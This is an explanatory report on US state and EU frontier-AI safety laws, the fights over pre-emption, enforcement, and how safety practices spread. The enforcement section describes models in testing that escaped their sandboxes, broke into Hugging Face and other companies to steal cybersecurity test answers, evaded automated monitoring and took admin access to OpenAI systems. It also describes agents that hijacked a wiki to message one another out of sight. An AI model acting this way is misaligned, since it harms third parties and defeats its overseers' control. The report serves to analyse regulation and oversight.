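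Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but think California must still build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They are sympathetic judges, since Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, also helped lead the expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

### What New York copied and what it added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, and so resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes bring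 the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amendments replaced the entire text of New York's original act. The new act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and also requires a published framework, incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Some of its wording is nearly identical to California's. In the bill posted on the New York State Senate website, legislators repeat California's declaration about transparency and due care, changing only a "but" to an "and".

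New York goes further than California in a few respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it has occurred, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. California allows 15 days. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with the state every two years and help fund the office that supervises them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

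That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks and insurers. Its power to write regulations may be the most important addition. According to MultiState, the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require more informative documents without passing another law.

Sources differ on the maximum penalty. BillTrack50, which tracks state bills, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives $1 million per violation.

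### The Illinois audit

New York's bill, like California's, once required an independent audit, but legislators removed the requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois also faced intense lobbying, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI, but kept its audit requirement. The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, otherwise follows the other two laws closely.

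| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Main difference from SB 53 | | 72-hour incident reports; office that can write rules | The audit |

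The audit provides part of the verification missing from "trust but verify", because an outsider will check whether a company did what its framework describes. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge what is disclosed. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that others wrote, while under the Illinois approach the audited company writes the rules itself. The audit therefore gives the company another reason to keep its promises modest.

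GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws were intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adding the audit. The shared wording makes some coordination likely. But California's law also requires incident reports, and legislators in all three states considered audits, so the laws look more like three attempts at roughly the same law that ended differently than a division of labour. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* claims only that a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, and notes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

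### A law about what a chatbot does

California passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. It took effect in January 2026.

Under SB 243, a company may not offer such a chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

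SB 243 is still partly management-based, because it requires the company to write and publish a protocol. But it also requires the product to show a hotline when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Anyone can check this by typing a suicidal message, whereas nobody outside a company can easily tell whether it followed its biosecurity framework. Enforcement is also more direct, because a person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, without waiting for the attorney general.

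Legislators could be specific here because the harm is well defined and visible in a single conversation. A comparable rule for loss of control would have to specify behaviour that shows a model is safe, and researchers can't yet identify such behaviour with confidence.

Even under SB 243, a company could appear to comply without improving its model's alignment. A simple filter could detect the word "suicide" and display a hotline number while the model kept giving terrible advice. This would breach the duty to prevent harmful content, but the breach would be much harder to prove than a missing hotline number. From July 2027 companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that it has many distressed users, or that it shows the notice to people who don't need it.

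### The attempts to override state law

Congress could override all these laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it has so far declined to do so. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and failed again.

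President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) says the administration cited the RAISE Act as one example of the state laws it wanted to replace.

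In a policy statement proposed in July, the Federal Trade Commission took the position that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the dispute and reports that Colorado replaced its act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The replacement mainly requires companies to give notice, and EPIC complained that it removed important testing requirements. Federal pressure may therefore have had some effect without a court ruling, although Colorado's legislature had also amended the act earlier.

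The pressure did not stop New York or Illinois. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

The most serious proposal in Congress has support from both parties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the draft as written would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

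The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. Under the bill, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Much of SB 243 would probably survive, because states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

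The bill would replace the state laws with something stricter in several ways:

- A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does at present.
- Large developers would need a yearly audit. The bill counts a developer as large if it has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, which would cover some well-funded start-ups that the states treat as small.
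- The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor need only ask whether a company kept to its own plan.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, or $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

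A company that wanted light regulation might therefore prefer the three state laws to the federal bill. The objection to pre-emption is that Congress could leave the rules unchanged for years while the technology changed, and no state could add to them. Trahan has moved towards addressing this objection. A revised summary of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force.

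That raises the question of who would decide which law is stronger. New York's 72-hour deadline would be easy to compare with a federal deadline, but a state audit that checks every promise in a company's framework would be harder to compare with a federal audit that checks fewer promises against a higher standard.

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by the end of November 2026. A House with a Democratic majority will inherit the question in January 2027, when New York's act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect.

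## Have the rules been enforced?

New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, which left California and the European Union with binding rules to enforce in 2026. That summer, AI models broke into other organisations' computers, an early test of both sets of rules. A California official said that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case. The EU sent the companies questions and, by December, was reportedly preparing formal investigations. Neither California nor the EU is known to have fined anyone.

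### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems the week before, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

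OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI gave these details in a technical report on 26 August and accepted that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

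On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) gives the Commission's first reaction. Meta disclosed a similar escape around the same time.

Another OpenAI case emerged in early September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's AI agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI then confirmed it and called it misalignment.

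None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, and under California's law that made a great deal of difference.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

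Three of the four kinds of event that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but under the law a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining kind of event, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the hack qualifies seems a closer question than Snow's answer suggests. METR and Redwood Research, a research group, assessed the hack independently and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid people. That could reasonably count as deceiving the developer to escape monitoring. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether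 they would deceive.

Still, officials would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and they could reasonably doubt that taking some test answers did so. At the hearing, Snow had less information than is available now, because the independent assessment came out 16 days later.

Even if the hack had met the threshold, the public would have seen at most an anonymised summary in 2027. People learned far more from what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. The law's main problem in this case is therefore that it let OpenAI decide whether to publish, and another developer could have kept quiet.

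Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, tougher bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. That bill's outside audits and penalties for property damage would have given OpenAI more reason to be careful. But it's hard to know whether the bill would have prevented the hack, because OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that raised the alarm in June, and its staff misjudged the alert.

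### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to make the law stricter. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models while a company is still training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development, so that a model can't get around internal controls. The incidents OpenAI has in mind involve conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

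This would fix the most obvious gap. The Hugging Face hack would clearly count, and the word "could" means a developer would not have to wait until somebody was hurt.

But the definition is also narrow in a way that suits developers. It covers only harm to third parties. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems, and that alone would apparently not have counted, even though a model that takes over its developer's computers threatens human control more directly than one that steals test answers. The takeover of the German wiki might not count either, because nobody has shown that the agents took anything confidential.

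In September OpenAI also backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 the year before. The other two concern children's use of companion chatbots and safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats.

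### The EU's first requests

Before August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies' cooperation. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June, after the Commission had asked for months, according to The Next Web.

The companies did cooperate over the summer incidents. Foo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before making the incidents public. On 31 July an official said that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which it gained the power to do two days later.

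The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler notes that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. In a later speech, Virkkunen said the questions also covered whether models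 run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It sent the copyright questions to more companies, over 30 in all. Many developers had published only a vague summary of their training data, or none. The Commission's first use of the new powers therefore concerned copyright at least as much as dangerous models.

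Such a request is a mild step, but the AI Office can escalate. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

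Most of the August questions were about procedures. A company can answer a question about evaluators' access by sending its contracts with them, but it can't prove with documents that its test environment will contain the next model. The AI Office would have to test the environment itself, or send someone who could. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

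### The German wiki and the incident report

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company two to 15 days to report, depending on the type of incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

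It is unclear whether any of those deadlines applied. Each covers a particular kind of damage, such as a serious cybersecurity breach or harm to property, and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage from the wiki case. The EU's rules are stricter than California's, but they too are hard to apply to a model that behaves alarmingly without hurting anybody.

Both systems also depend on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover of the wiki, and Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems. Even a strict deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident is of little use if the company doesn't notice it.

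### From questions to a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to Constantin. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. On the same day the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor what new models do (the European Commission describes the agenda).

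Uuk reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It requested information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions are more searching than the August questions because they start from known failures. A company that had followed all its procedures would still have to explain why its models ended up in someone else's computers.

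On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and might open them that month or in January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some news outlets had described the October requests as an investigation, but no formal proceedings had begun by then.

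### Does the AI Act cover models that nobody has released?

The Commission may have trouble proving a breach, because the incidents happened during tests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face hack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI attributes the hack mainly to an internal research model that it never released.

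The Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the text in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*. If OpenAI's research model was not legally a general-purpose model, it could not have been classed as one with systemic risk, however capable it was.

Virkkunen disagrees, and said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's sources, one possible legal argument is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

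The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, offers some support for the view that a company has duties before it releases a model. The code calls for a company to have a safety framework ready and to test a model well before release, and these steps would make little sense if the company's duties began only at release.

However, those steps assume that the company intends to sell the model. A model built only for research might never enter the system. The dispute is therefore about whether the Act regulates how a company develops all its models, or only how it develops those it later puts on the market. Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies have the more natural reading of Article 2(8), but the result would be strange, because a company could avoid the rules by keeping its most dangerous model to itself, even if that model then attacked people outside the company.

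The AI Office might be able to avoid the question. OpenAI must protect the infrastructure of its released models, and its agents gained high-level access to part of its cloud systems. If those systems held a released model, OpenAI might have breached this duty regardless of the agents' legal status. Similarly, Anthropic could not easily rely on an exemption for work done before release if some of the Claude models involved had already been released.

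OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties had applied for nearly a year by then, but the companies might also object to a penalty for something that happened before anybody could enforce them.

Küsters thinks the gap is structural, since developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Aviation solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from tests, through the code, guidance on Article 55, or a separate mechanism. Until it does, the public will mostly depend on companies' willingness to disclose such incidents.

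### OpenAI's two frameworks

The most specific public allegation that a company broke one of these laws is about missing paperwork. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model in four risk categories and give it a tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. The categories, which include harmful manipulation and loss of control, are the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both sets of rules.

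OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models give no tiers and have no sections for the four categories. The cards instead report tests under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which has different categories and thresholds. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under this older framework.

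OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI's practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

OpenAI's reply may explain why it has two frameworks, but it doesn't explain the missing tiers. The newer document defines its own tiers and commits OpenAI to assigning them, which would be unnecessary if it were only a guide for regulators to what OpenAI does under the older one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, points out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

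OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. It might have assigned them internally or included them in the confidential reports it must send to the EU's AI Office. That could answer the charge that it ignored its framework. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. If the tiers are the results of those assessments, leaving them out is hard to justify, unless OpenAI removed them for a reason the law allows, such as public safety. In that case, it would have to describe and justify the omission.

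OpenAI could also argue that it reported the same information under other names. This argument is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, since a reader who knows that Astra is "Critical" learns at least as much as one who knows that it is in tier three. The argument is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. SB 53 also names loss of control as a catastrophic risk but doesn't mention harmful manipulation, so the attorney general would probably have a stronger case on loss of control.

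On the published facts, the allegation looks plausible but unproven. Even if proven, it would reveal little about safety. OpenAI could settle the complaint by adding a page of tiers to each system card, without running another test or changing a model. It might also have tested Astra thoroughly for loss of control and still broken the law by not recording the result in the form it promised. The Midas Project would have had much less basis for a complaint if OpenAI had written a vaguer framework without tiers.

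### Penalties so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have penalised a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In the EU, this is partly because the enforcement powers are so new, and the AI Office spent the first four months after they took effect gathering information. California has no known enforcement case, over the missing tiers or anything else.

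The Next Web reports that fifteen other American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face hack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. Alabama has no frontier AI law, so its attorney general must be relying on more general powers.

The AI Act allows much larger fines than SB 53. If each of OpenAI's three releases counted as one violation of SB 53, the company would owe at most $3 million. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company for ignoring its questions, misleading it or obstructing its tests of a model, even if the company has broken no safety rule. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be fined over their responses to the requests they were sent, even if the research exemption turns out to protect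 the tests themselves.

Large fines also carry political risk. When the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its Digital Markets Act, a separate law on competition, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response. The first companies to face a formal investigation under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would probably be American too. The Commission will have to decide whether to risk the same reaction over a case its own lawyers may not be sure of winning.

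## Did the rules cause the practices to spread?

No developer is known to have paid a fine under these rules. If the rules have changed what companies do, it is mainly because companies wanted to meet deadlines, look responsible or avoid later penalties. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the leading companies had adopted most of the practices before any government required them.

### Which came first

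For each practice, the table lists the earliest clear case in a leading developer's products, the first pledge companies made to a government, and the first binding rule written for AI.

| Practice | First use by a leading developer | First pledge to a government | First binding AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | January 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT | None | None |
| Outside red-teaming | April 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 | July 2023, White House | None that requires outsiders; the EU has required adversarial testing since August 2025 |
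| System cards | April 2022, DALL·E 2; March 2023, GPT-4 | July 2023, White House | January 2026, California |
| Safety frameworks | September 2023, Anthropic | May 2024, Seoul | January 2026, California |
| Watermarking | April 2022, DALL·E 2 (a visible mark) | July 2023, White House | January 2023, China; August 2026, EU |
| Weight security | No clear start; OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private from June 2020 | July 2023, White House | August 2025, EU |
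| Incident reporting | March 2023, OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT data leak | July 2023, White House (only to "work toward" sharing information) | August 2025, EU |

In every row, a leading company used the practice before both the first pledge and the first law. For example, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for faults in GPT-4 and described their work in the system card, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing and reporting.

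Watermarking is the only practice that a binding rule covered before the American pledge. China has required labels on synthetic content since January 2023. Chinese companies have since helped write the detailed rules, including Alibaba, which helped draft a binding national standard on labelling, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

Nearly every chatbot developer uses some version of training on human feedback, the only alignment technique in the table, though no government has required it. Developers probably adopted it because it made models more useful, and a company without it would have had a worse product. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but lacked this training.

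California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all developers reported enough. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies the law covers "are basically already doing these things".

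This is partly because legislators narrowed the parts of SB 53 that would have required something new. The July 2025 draft, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have made developers report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. It would also have made them report a model that deceived them to get around monitoring, even if the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack would have fitted the draft's wording much more easily than it fits the final law.

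A company can adopt a practice before a rule exists because it expects one or hopes to make one unnecessary. Anthropic published its first scaling policy two months after it signed the White House commitments and six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Even if a rule played no part in a practice's invention, the rule may lead other companies to copy the practice.

### Deadlines

Safety frameworks provide the best evidence that deadlines matter. Seven of the 12 companies that have a framework first published it in February 2025, when the Seoul signers' frameworks were due. It is unlikely that all seven chose that month independently.

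The legal deadlines of 2026 seem to have had a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also reports that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

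OpenAI's timing suggests that it paid more attention to the EU's rules than to California's. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect but two months before the EU could enforce its rules. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the EU code.

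Companies did not respond to every deadline. The AI Act has required them to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, but a year later many had published only a vague summary or none. Lack of enforcement can't fully explain this, since companies responded to the Seoul deadline, which also had no penalty. A more likely explanation is that a safety framework is easy to publish and makes a company look responsible, whereas a detailed list of training data could help copyright holders sue. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

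Even companies that met a deadline might have done the same thing later without it. Some of the seven might have published a framework by the end of 2025 anyway, as customers and journalists began to ask why they had none.

### Documents that companies wrote for the law

Some documents appear to have been written only for compliance. OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", and named California's law and the EU code. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

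These documents are good evidence that the law changed what companies publish, but weaker evidence that it changed how they handle risk. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If so, the company might manage its models in much the same way without the newer document.

A lesser-known California law, AB 2013, is a clearer test because it requires information that most companies had been unwilling to give. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available in the state have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic each posted new material in response, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

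PYMNTS, a business news site, describes the early documents as broad and generalised. They closely follow the law's phrase "high-level summary" and leave out details of particular datasets that the companies regard as commercially sensitive. A researcher therefore could not use them to find out whether a model had learned from a particular archive of books.

xAI sued to block AB 2013. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments. A company has little reason to go to court over a rule that asks only for what it already does. The lawsuit therefore suggests that AB 2013, although modest, demands more new disclosure from xAI than the company was willing to make by itself.

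SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public will not see these summaries. Leading companies had already tested models before using them internally, but no earlier American rule required them to report the results to a state on a schedule.

### Transparency as the rules multiplied

If the pledges and laws had made companies steadily more open, average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index should have kept rising. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the index since 2023. They score major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or how it tests for risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in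 May 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025.

The set of companies changed each year, but six appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Average of the six** | **36** | **54** | **43** |

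Much of this movement comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, and the companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, reworking 36 and adding 55. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

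Still, some of the decline is real, because companies withheld information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 OpenAI said that Microsoft Azure provided its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported how many chips it used, but later reported only their type and the total hours they ran.

The index covers the period of voluntary pledges and shows no sign that those pledges led to a lasting rise in openness. It doesn't test the binding laws, because the researchers finished collecting information in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began and before California's did. A company could also keep its White House promises and still lose points, because the index includes many other topics, such as energy use and the largest customers.

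One indicator does come close to the White House promise of public reports. A company earns the point if it tests for risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. That is three of the six White House signers in the group and one of the seven other companies. Signers did better, as one would expect if the pledge had worked, but the comparison covers very few companies, and Amazon, Google and Meta did not earn the point despite having signed.

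### Signers and refusers

In the same scoring, the eight companies that signed the EU code averaged 45 points, and the five that did not averaged 34. The signers include xAI, which signed only one chapter. Most of the difference came from what companies disclose about the use of their models, such as their usage policies.

This gap more likely reflects the kind of company that chose to sign the code than the code's own effect. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the code, because the EU published it when their work was half done. They had little reason to play down its influence, since Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the code.

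The signers' lead also depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, they would lead by only four points. Mistral, which signed the whole code, fell 37 points between 2024 and 2025 to 18, while Meta, which refused to sign, fell 29 points to 31.

A later edition might find a larger difference, but it would still be hard to interpret, because refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company from the AI Act, and California's rules apply regardless of who signed. This may be why Meta and xAI updated their safety frameworks in 2026, as did the companies that had signed the whole code. For a proper comparison, researchers would need similar companies that no rule covers, and few frontier developers are free of such rules.

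### Customers, reputation and incidents

Customers appear to influence developers more than the code does. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. That gap is more than three times the gap between signers and non-signers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model. IBM uses its openness as a selling point with such customers.

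Concern for their reputation seems to lead companies to do enough to avoid embarrassment. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

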